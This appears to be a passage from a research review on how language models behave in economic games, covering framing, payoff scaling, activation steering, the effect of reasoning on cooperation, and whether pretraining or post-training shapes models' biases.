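An experimenter can also run the reverse test, keeping every payoff and changing only the names of the options, the story around them, the language or the units. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define when such a rewording leaves the game unchanged. Every option in the old wording must correspond to exactly one option in the new wording, and each pair of choices must give both players the same payoffs as the corresponding pair did before. Renaming "cooperate" as "Circle" and "defect" as "Square" meets this condition if the payoffs stay the same. A player passes the test if it picks "Circle" as often as it picked "cooperate".

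People can play a game differently when only its name changes. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". Later accounts usually say that about a third of the students cooperated at first under the Wall Street name and about two-thirds under the Community name. The name affected play far more than expected by the people asked to predict the players' moves, and players' reputations didn't help to tell cooperators from defectors.

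Reacting to a game's name can be reasonable. Both players hear it, so if people tend to cooperate more in a Community Game, the name is evidence about how the partner will play. In a repeated game, that is a reason to start by cooperating. A change in play is therefore a sign of brittleness only where the wording gives no hint about the partner. Experimenters who work with people often remove such hints. Gao and Raffo point to a human experiment in which players chose between yellow and blue, with no mention of game theory.

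### Business meetings and conversations between friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games, each set in five stories. In one story, two chief executives meet on business, and in another, two friends talk and hope to reach a compromise. Each model made 300 choices for each combination of game and story. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the business story, then in the friends story.

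| Game | Choice that earns the player most | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect, whatever the partner does | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of the partner's choice | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag hunt | The same as the partner's choice | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | Cooperate, whatever the partner does | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

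The story about friends might suggest that the partner will cooperate. That would justify the change in the stag hunt, where cooperating earns 10 points with a cooperator and 2 with a defector, while defecting earns 5 with a cooperator and 3 with a defector. Cooperating is the better choice there if the partner's chance of cooperating is above one in six. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, expecting the partner to cooperate is no reason to cooperate, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

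In snowdrift, the same expectation should reduce cooperation. Cooperating earns 5 points with a cooperator and 3 with a defector, while defecting earns 10 and 2, so cooperating is better only if the partner has less than a one-in-six chance of cooperating. But GPT-4 went from never cooperating to cooperating almost every time. A player who cared only about its own points wouldn't make that change because it expected its partner to cooperate. The story may also have changed what the player was supposed to care about, since friends looking for a compromise don't usually try to take as much as possible.

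Lorè and Heydari published these rates only as charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated the figures in the table from those charts and ran no models themselves. They scored how similarly each model played in the two stories, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical play. Before reporting the scores, they shrank all differences by 30% as a precaution, though they say the 30% isn't an estimate of chart-reading error. Without the shrinkage, the friends story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points, and the scores were about 0.95 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for Llama 2.

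GPT-3.5 scores best because it cooperated little in either story, even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating is always the better choice. A model can therefore play consistently and still play badly. All three models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Multiplying every penalty by the same number

Changing the units of the payoffs is a stricter test than changing the story, because units give no information about the partner. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves every comparison between them the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* describes such a test with five models, each playing a copy of itself for ten rounds. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation. If both players choose Option A, each gets a penalty of 6, and if both choose Option B, each gets a penalty of 2. If they choose differently,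 the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option B is therefore the cooperative choice.

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompt in five languages and told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. That produced 10,000 games.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Effect of the "cooperative" instruction, factors up to 0.1 | Effect of the "cooperative" instruction, factors from 0.25 |
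|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

The last two columns show cooperation with the "cooperative" instruction minus cooperation with the "selfish" one. The lowest and highest rates would differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large that difference usually gets. The real differences were larger than chance would plausibly produce in all five models, though they were small for Claude and Qwen.

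Theory predicts that scaling the penalties has no effect only if the penalties are all that matters to the player. A player that also valued loyalty to its accomplice might cooperate when loyalty adds a few hundredths of a point to its penalty and defect when it adds thousands. Its cooperation should then fall as the penalties grow. Qwen's did fall slightly, but GPT's and Grok's rose, so loyalty can't be the general explanation. The changes were largest at factors of 1 or below. The researchers suggest that models may handle fractions differently because small decimals are rare in payoff tables and are split into tokens differently. They also mention post-training and a distorted version of how people react to high stakes as possible causes, but their design can't distinguish between these explanations. In people, the size of the stakes usually has a modest effect that runs in one direction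 within a game.

With fractional penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The interrogation story may partly explain this, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Using the same penalties with a different story would test this, but the story would not explain why the effect changed direction with scale in Claude and Gemini.

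Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others, and in four of the five models it was largest in English. However, the researchers caution against attributing these differences to language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. A model that took the numbers as rewards would always earn more by choosing Option B, which the researchers count as cooperation. High cooperation in those languages could therefore be selfish play by a model that misread the numbers. Comparisons of different scales within one language don't have this problem, because the wording stays the same.

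### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested which part of a prompt a model responds to. They had copies of four open models play 50 rounds against each other with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They instructed each model to maximise its own total and answer with one word. The original prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and included the fact that mutual defection is its Nash equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by changing alone.

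They then changed the prompt in stages. The table gives the average cooperation rate at each stage.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, each payoff doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
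| Options renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated in nearly every round when the options were named Cooperate and Defect. They no longer did so under the new names, although the payoff table still showed which choice benefits both players. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the wording produced the cooperation. But when the researchers made the models always output their most probable word instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round even with Circle and Square.

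At first, the smallest model did the opposite, defecting when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating far more when the prompt described the same payoffs neutrally. It seems to have defected because it recognised a famous game whose textbook answer is to defect.

Constant cooperation was profitable in this setting, though Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat it as a failure to play the equilibrium. Over 50 rounds, two cooperators earn 150 points each, while two defectors earn 50 each. The players weren't told when the game would end, so they couldn't reason backwards from the last round. The wording also gave each player useful evidence of what its opponent would do, because the opponent was a copy that read the same words and responded the same way.

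When one of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, both players soon defected in almost every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe this as contagion, but a reciprocator should stop cooperating with a persistent defector. The prompt's wording seems to have started the cooperation, and the partner's behavior then determined whether it continued. The cooperation is still fragile, because it fails when a prompt renames the same options.

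To see how the models play without familiar words or payoffs, the researchers randomly generated 48 two-player games and always called the options Circle and Square. Six of the games had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In these six, the three models that had cooperated constantly before now cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B never cooperated more than 1% of the time. The payoffs also differ from those in the original game, so the change in wording can't account for the whole drop. In one of the six, mutual cooperation earns each player only one point more per round than mutual defection, compared with two in the original.

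The models didn't calculate carefully under the neutral wording either. The pairs' overall choices came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. No model came near equilibrium in the 12 games where the only equilibrium requires players to vary their choices at random. In five of those games, when Llama-3-8B always gave its most probable answer, its two copies repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, and one copy kept its choice despite losing every remaining round.

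### Reading and steering the choice inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the models' internal activations. A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the method Ni and Zou used to look for unspoken answers, applies that conversion to earlier layers. It shows roughly what the model would answer if processing stopped there.

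In Llama-3-8B, the lens showed Defect as more likely for the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the last layer. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B showed a similar late rise but ended at 82% and 59%, respectively. When the researchers renamed the options Circle and Square, the late rise in Llama-3-8B disappeared. They call the rise a "cooperative override" that the words trigger, and found it in the base version of the model too.

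The link between this pattern and the models' play is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report that the final readings match how much the three models cooperate when reasoning before answering. Yet Llama-3-70B, which had the highest reading for cooperation, defected almost constantly in those games. The researchers misread its score, which stands for mutual defection, as full cooperation. Llama-3-8B's play also changed greatly when they removed the name of the game, while its lens curve hardly changed, so something other than the late rise must have produced the change in play. The lens prompts also lacked the usual chat formatting, which could make a model respond differently.

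To show that the pattern affects choices, the researchers changed the activations directly in Llama-3-8B. They found a direction in the model's internal space by comparing its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then fixed the strength of the activation along that direction at one layer, at the point where the model chooses. Moving this strength from one extreme to the other steadily raised the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text. A cruder method that added the direction throughout the prompt had similar effects but made the text break down at high strengths.

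This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice, but weaker evidence that it represents cooperation. When the team repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the three new directions were very similar to each other but almost unrelated to the original. Fixing the strength along the new direction had little effect on play.

A test with the stag hunt also gives reason to doubt that the direction represents cooperation. Hunting the stag requires both players to cooperate, while a player can safely hunt the hare alone. Pushing the model in this direction made it choose the hare more often. The direction may control something about the choice between two listed options that happens to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

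### Rewordings that change little

Some experiments found that play stayed stable when the wording changed. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play 2,700 ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their version, a rejection leads to a new offer, and after five failed rounds both players get nothing. They report that the choice of prompt template had no significant effect on the results.

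Their prompts also told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, which had a large effect on the outcomes. Such an instruction gives a model a clear idea of how to play, so the rest of the wording may have little effect. The main experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since it had only ten games for each combination of model, instructions and reasoning method.

Play was also stable in other games. Gemma 4 31B ignored the default under every wording of the threshold game run by Montero-Porras and colleagues, and GPT-4 kept defecting through nearly all the rewordings that Akata and colleagues tried. This seems to conflict with Lorè and Heydari's finding that a story about friends turned GPT-4 from a constant defector into an almost constant cooperator. But that story gave a reason to be generous, unlike the cooking competition that Akata and colleagues used as one of their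 cover stories.

When a model always makes the same choice, its sensitivity to wording can also be hard to detect. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the three larger models kept cooperating through three changes to the original prompt. Testing only those changes would have made the models look robust, but a fourth showed how much their choices depended on the names of the options.

### Separating information from phrasing

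An experimenter could test whether a model uses a game's label as evidence about its partner by supplying that evidence in another way. The prompt could state, for instance, that the partner is a program that copies the player's last move. The names "Community Game" and "Wall Street Game" would then add no information about the partner, so a model that had used the name as evidence should play the same way under both. Any remaining difference would have to come from the phrasing, or from ideas about how one ought to behave in a community or on Wall Street. Also telling the player to care only about its own points would reduce the influence of those ideas.

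A second check uses the partner's record. A name is useful evidence in the first round, when the player has no other evidence, but after 20 rounds the partner's moves are much better evidence. An informative name should therefore matter less as the game goes on, unless the first few moves set off lasting cooperation or retaliation. To rule out this effect of early moves, the experimenter could show a model the same 20-round record under different names and compare its next moves.

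Multiplying a penalty by a constant provides no evidence about the partner, so payoff scaling needs neither check, and Grok's change from 27% to 91% is the clearest sign of brittleness among these results. Having people play the same scaled games would be useful, since they might also react to fractions. Christoph Engel, Max Grossmann and Axel Ockenfels have published a toolkit for including models in experiments with human participants and have applied it to framed prisoner's dilemmas.

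## What happens when a model reasons before it chooses

In several of the experiments with defaults and reworded games, researchers made the model answer immediately with a single word or number. Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning first. This reasoning might correct a quick social rule where the rule doesn't fit, or remove one that was working well. Psychologists have debated for more than a decade whether reasoning has these effects in people.

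### Habit and deliberation in people

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game, where players can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, cooperated more than people who took longer. Rand and colleagues explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis, according to which people turn strategies that succeed in daily life into habits and apply them automatically to situations that look familiar. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* adds that daily life often involves repeated dealings in which reputation and the threat of sanctions matter, so the habit usually favours cooperation. Someone who stops to think may notice that a one-off game with strangers has no such consequences and override the habit.

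The evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that intuition favors cooperation, is disputed. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) explains that many participants in the key experiments missed the time limit, and that the effect appeared only when researchers left them out of the analysis. The paper's own improved tests supported the hypothesis. However, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal, 2019) found in two studies with 1,066 people that higher trust didn't make intuitive choices more cooperative, although the researchers had predicted from the hypothesis that it would.

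Under the hypothesis, thinking gives people no reason to stop cooperating when cooperation also serves their own interest, as the title of *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* states. Habits can also change during a game. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes how defection gradually becomes people's intuitive choice when most of their partners defect.

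### One-off games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in models. In their public goods game, four players each receive 100 points and either keep or contribute all of them. The experimenters double the contributions and split them equally among the four. A contributor gets 50 of its own points back, so keeping them earns 50 more whatever the others do. Yet each player ends up with 200 points if everybody contributes and 100 if nobody does.

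GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out reasoning steps first, the rate fell sharply by the fifth or sixth step and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%. But the request to reconsider may itself have prompted the model to change its answer, and because nearly all the first answers were cooperative, almost any change would lower the rate.

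The prompt didn't give GPT-4o a goal. In one trial, the model divided its decision into five steps. The last step, about uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, added the goal that makes keeping the points the right answer.

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials for each game. The prisoner's dilemma here is a single round in which giving up 100 points earns the partner 200. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points with a partner who has no say. Each cell lists the figure for the version without built-in reasoning first, then the figure for the version with it.

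| Pair | Dictator game: average share given away | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but only the Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning, and there it hardly fell outside the dictator game. The large drops are between separately released models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, defected in 97% of its prisoner's dilemmas, so a model doesn't need built-in reasoning to give the self-interested answer.

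Three further games measured punishment, and punishing always meant giving up points. GPT-4o punished a player for taking points from somebody else in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. When a partner had given nothing in return for the model's own gift, GPT-4o punished in 13% of trials and o1 in 4%. In the ultimatum game, o1 was willing to accept a slightly lower offer than GPT-4o, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less than the non-reasoning versions when a partner had given them nothing in return, but more in the other two games.

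Reasoning also gives up the speed of a simple rule. The average answer took o1 26 seconds and GPT-4o less than two.

### Groups that can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Unlike players in a one-off game, these agents could respond to each other. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of two institutions and decides how much to pay into its fund. The fund grows by 60% and the members share it equally. In the sanctioning institution, members can then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. Each agent earns 52 tokens if everybody contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

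| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Contributions of 5 or less | Joined the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% | 100% |
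| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The reasoning models (the lower five rows) contributed less than the other models, and less than the 18.3 tokens people contributed in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted. The researchers describe reasoning models as free-riders, which fits the two o1 models, but o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly contributed a fixed, middling amount.

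Only o3-mini can be compared with itself at different levels of reasoning effort. As effort rose, its agents contributed more but earned less. At high effort, contributions of that size should have earned each agent about 47 tokens, but they earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment is the most likely cause, because each punishment token costs the group four tokens in total, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. But the high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview, so they could reflect one group that punished unusually heavily.

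Agents whose written reasons are arithmetically correct can still earn less than agents whose reasons are not. o1-mini justified contributing nothing by writing that this would "maximize my own payoff", which is right within a single round. Llama explained a contribution of all 20 tokens by saying that it would increase the project's earnings and so its own. That is wrong unless its generosity makes others more generous, because a contributor in a group of seven gets back only 0.23 of each token. Llama's groups still earned seven tokens more per agent in each round than o1-mini's.

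### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three newer models that can reason at length (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, while extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating as they exploited it. The model was told the partner's reputation in advance and saw a picture of the partner's face after each round.

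The newer models were no less cooperative overall than the older ones, cooperating in 52% to 57% of rounds compared with 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The partner's facial expression influenced the older models but had no overall effect on the newer ones. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models sensibly rely on the partner's moves and use weaker cues mainly when the stronger ones conflict.

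The improvement is clearer in a control game, the harmony game, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they matched a partner's defection and so earned less. The newer models always cooperated. They still did better than the older models when given less room to reason, so part of the gain may come from their training rather than from reasoning before they choose.

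De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a clean test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Affonso did this with two models across ten cooperation games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Haiku also responded to partners in nearly the same way in both modes. But the models still wrote some visible reasoning when extended thinking was off, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o went from no written reasoning to several steps, which may explain why its behaviour changed so much more.

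Small models with built-in reasoning behave more like o1. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that open reasoning models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters put too much weight on immediate payoffs. Several reciprocated more after a short reminder to maximise their total payoff across all rounds. Models post-trained to follow instructions but not to reason instead often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them.

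Models that don't reason aren't necessarily stable cooperators either. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but 25% when it could see 80. The results varied greatly between runs, and the researchers describe the collapse as dependent on chance rather than systematic retaliation.

### The other two behaviours

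Reasoning also made models conform less in Soffer and colleagues' experiments and follow defaults less in Halimeh and colleagues' shop experiment, but neither study could show that the models judged better.

Reasoning before choosing had a less uniform effect in repeated games. It hardly changed the behaviour of the two models that Affonso compared, but in the labelled games of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting.

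Conformity, default-following and reciprocity may weaken for the same reason when a model reasons before it chooses. An immediate answer depends heavily on what stands out in the prompt, such as a repeated option letter, a ticked box or the word "Cooperate". If the model first writes several paragraphs of argument, its answer probably depends more on the argument's conclusion. Whether that improves the choice depends on where the argument comes from.

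### Calculation, textbook answer or borrowed goal

A model might work out the best choice from the payoffs, or it might recognise a famous game and recall the textbook answer. Writing an analysis might also make it imitate analytical text, including the usual assumption that each player cares only about its own points. All three lead to defection in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't use that game to tell them apart.

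*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) provides direct evidence that models recognise games. In one sample response, a model that had to divide $100 between itself and a "public pot" identified the task as a public goods game. It wrote that a purely rational player would contribute nothing but that real people often deviate from this out of fairness, and it decided on a small contribution. Both the zero-contribution solution and the fairness exception are standard textbook material.

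A borrowed goal would explain why GPT-4o introduced self-interest into a prompt that didn't mention it. It would also explain a result in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which tested agents on tasks where they could help each other at no disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, though a model that had calculated how to reach a shared objective would have had little reason to bargain. The researchers caution that such reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

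As with Axelrod's payoffs, changing one number in Li and Shirado's public goods game would show whether a model is calculating or recalling a known answer. If the experimenters multiply contributions by more than four instead of doubling them, each contributor gets back more than it puts in. With a factor of five, it gets back 125 points for its own 100, so a model that calculates should contribute. The harmony game makes a similar change to the prisoner's dilemma, and the newer models passed it, so they aren't just recalling a solution, at least where the better choice is obvious.

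Stating the goal would test the third possibility. If the prompt asks for the highest group total, a model that calculates should contribute everything in the original game. Jung and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by reminding models that all rounds counted. Several models then reciprocated more, so their earlier defections probably came from an assumption about the goal rather than an inability to reciprocate.

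### When the habit earns more

For a user who wants only points from a single game with strangers, o1's defection is an improvement, but in repeated play it can leave the whole group worse off. Li and Shirado also ran their public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four. They didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 earned 740.

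These figures seem to count a group's gain beyond the points it received in each round. Each contribution of 100 points returns 200 to the group, a net gain of 100, so 3,932 points correspond to about 39 contributions out of 40, and 740 to about seven. Each GPT-4o player gained roughly 980 points and each o1 player 185, on top of the 1,000 every player received.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. A user choosing an agent for such a group would therefore be tempted to pick o1, although everyone would do better if all users picked GPT-4o. GPT-4o's cooperation was conditional, however. It contributed less and less when it played with o1, while o1 contributed somewhat more, and in evenly mixed groups cooperation settled below 50%.

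The newer models fall into this trap less often, since they cooperate with generous partners for most of a game. With these partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated to the end, while GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, the last round, which earned it 7 points instead of 5. The scripted partners couldn't anticipate this, but De Melo and colleagues warn that a real counterpart who knows which model it faces could time its own defection, for example to round 19 against GPT-5.2.

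## Where the behaviours come from: pretraining and post-training

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperates in the last round of a game and GPT-5.2 defects, although their developers presumably trained both on much of the same public text. Post-training is an obvious possible cause of the difference, since each company does it in its own way. Models from many developers, however, yield to a unanimous group, which suggests that this behaviour comes from the text they share.

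A model may copy a social behaviour from human writing during pretraining. If so, the base model should already show it, and models tuned from the same base should resemble each other. Post-training may instead introduce the behaviour, for instance through example answers that people wrote or through judges who prefer agreeable replies. In that case, the base model should lack it, and models tuned on the same data should resemble each other. Pretraining may also supply the behaviour, which post-training then amplifies or restrains.

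### Swapping the tuning data

An early comparison pointed to post-training as the source of these behaviours. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested base models and their tuned versions on questions that reveal human biases, such as the certainty effect. People who prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 often choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The bias score is how much more often a model picks the option the bias favours when the question contains the feature that triggers the bias than when it doesn't.

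The certainty effect score rose from 0.00 in GPT-3 to 0.67 in its tuned successor, text-davinci-003, and from 0.03 in Mistral 7B to 0.29 in its tuned version. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, also grew in every model family. The decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option changes the choice between the other two, increased in some cases and decreased in others. The team concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

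But a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the tuning data contained the bias or only brought out something the base model had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two with a method they call cross-tuning. They needed two models whose biases respond differently to tuning, and chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
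|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then tuned each of the two base models on its own instruction data and on the other's. Because chance in training also affects bias scores, they ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models. They scored each model on 32 biases, including status quo bias and favouritism towards one's own group.

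Most OLMo models kept their negative scores for the certainty effect and for valid arguments, and most T5 models kept their positive ones. If the instruction data had caused these differences, OLMo should have acquired T5's biases from T5's data. The team also measured how well the 12 models fall into groups, using a silhouette score that is 1 for tight, separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. All three scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but the base model evidently matters more than the instruction data.

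OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. To save computing power, the team also trained only a small set of added weights, which might limit how far tuning can change a model. Both problems are smaller in a second comparison, which used versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully tuned on two instruction datasets. Grouping these models by base model again worked better than grouping them by instruction dataset.

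The 2025 result changes the earlier conclusion but is consistent with the earlier scores. The two base models had bias scores close to zero, yet the same kind of tuning moved their scores in different directions. Pretraining seems to give a model a disposition that may appear only after tuning, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias. Testing only the base model could therefore miss a disposition it had learned from text. None of the 32 biases involves repeated games, so the result is not direct evidence about reciprocity.

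### How closely base models resemble people

If base models copy people, they should be good at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with more than 208,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the participant's actual response.

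Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Reasoning tasks had some of the largest gaps. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human heuristics that the base model had captured.

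This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that tuning makes models more biased in human ways, because the two measures differ. A tuned model can show a human bias more strongly than people do and so predict individual people worse. Base models also have an advantage in this test, because continuing a transcript of somebody else's session is close to the pretraining task, whereas an agent has to make its own choices.

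Post-training doesn't have to reduce models' resemblance to people. Tuning the Centaur model on human responses from some of these experiments made it better at predicting people's behaviour, even on tasks outside its training set.

### Longer records and less cooperation

Reciprocity depends on what an agent can see of its partner's past, and the effect of a longer record depends on training. In *The Memory Curse*, copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the prompt showed more past rounds. In a trust game, for example, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

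Longer histories probably reduce cooperation because they keep old defections in view. When a prompt shows only the last two rounds, a stray defection soon drops out and the players can start afresh. When it shows 80, the defection stays visible along with every retaliation that followed. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long invented one in which the players cooperated, which suggests that the content of the record mattered and not just its length.

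Several of the same researchers then looked for the training stage at which the curse appears. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used seven open model families whose developers had released a base model, a version tuned with supervision on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven dilemmas and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round.

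The second and third columns below cover the six games with two options. The last column shows contributions in a public goods game with 40 visible rounds, as a contributor's return per unit contributed falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Training stage | Change in cooperation, 40 visible rounds instead of 2 | Families in which cooperation fell | Contribution rate as the return falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 | 59.8% to 57.2% |
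| Supervised tuning | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 | 43.2% to 33.7% |
| Preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 | 42.2% to 31.4% |

Most of the added decline was already present after supervised tuning. The further 2.8-point decline from preference or reward training could be chance, because its interval includes zero.

The base models' steadiness may partly reflect a weak grasp of the task. In a donation game, they gave 53% to 54% of the time at every payoff level, while the models after supervised tuning gave 13% to 16% of the time. A longer history would do little to reduce cooperation in a model that chooses nearly at random. Random choice can't explain everything, since base models volunteered 81% of the time when volunteering took little from their payoff and 70% when it took a lot. Cooperation also fell by 7.6 and 6.0 points with the longer history in the base models of two families,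 InternLM2 and Nemotron, so it must have risen by about one point on average in the other five.

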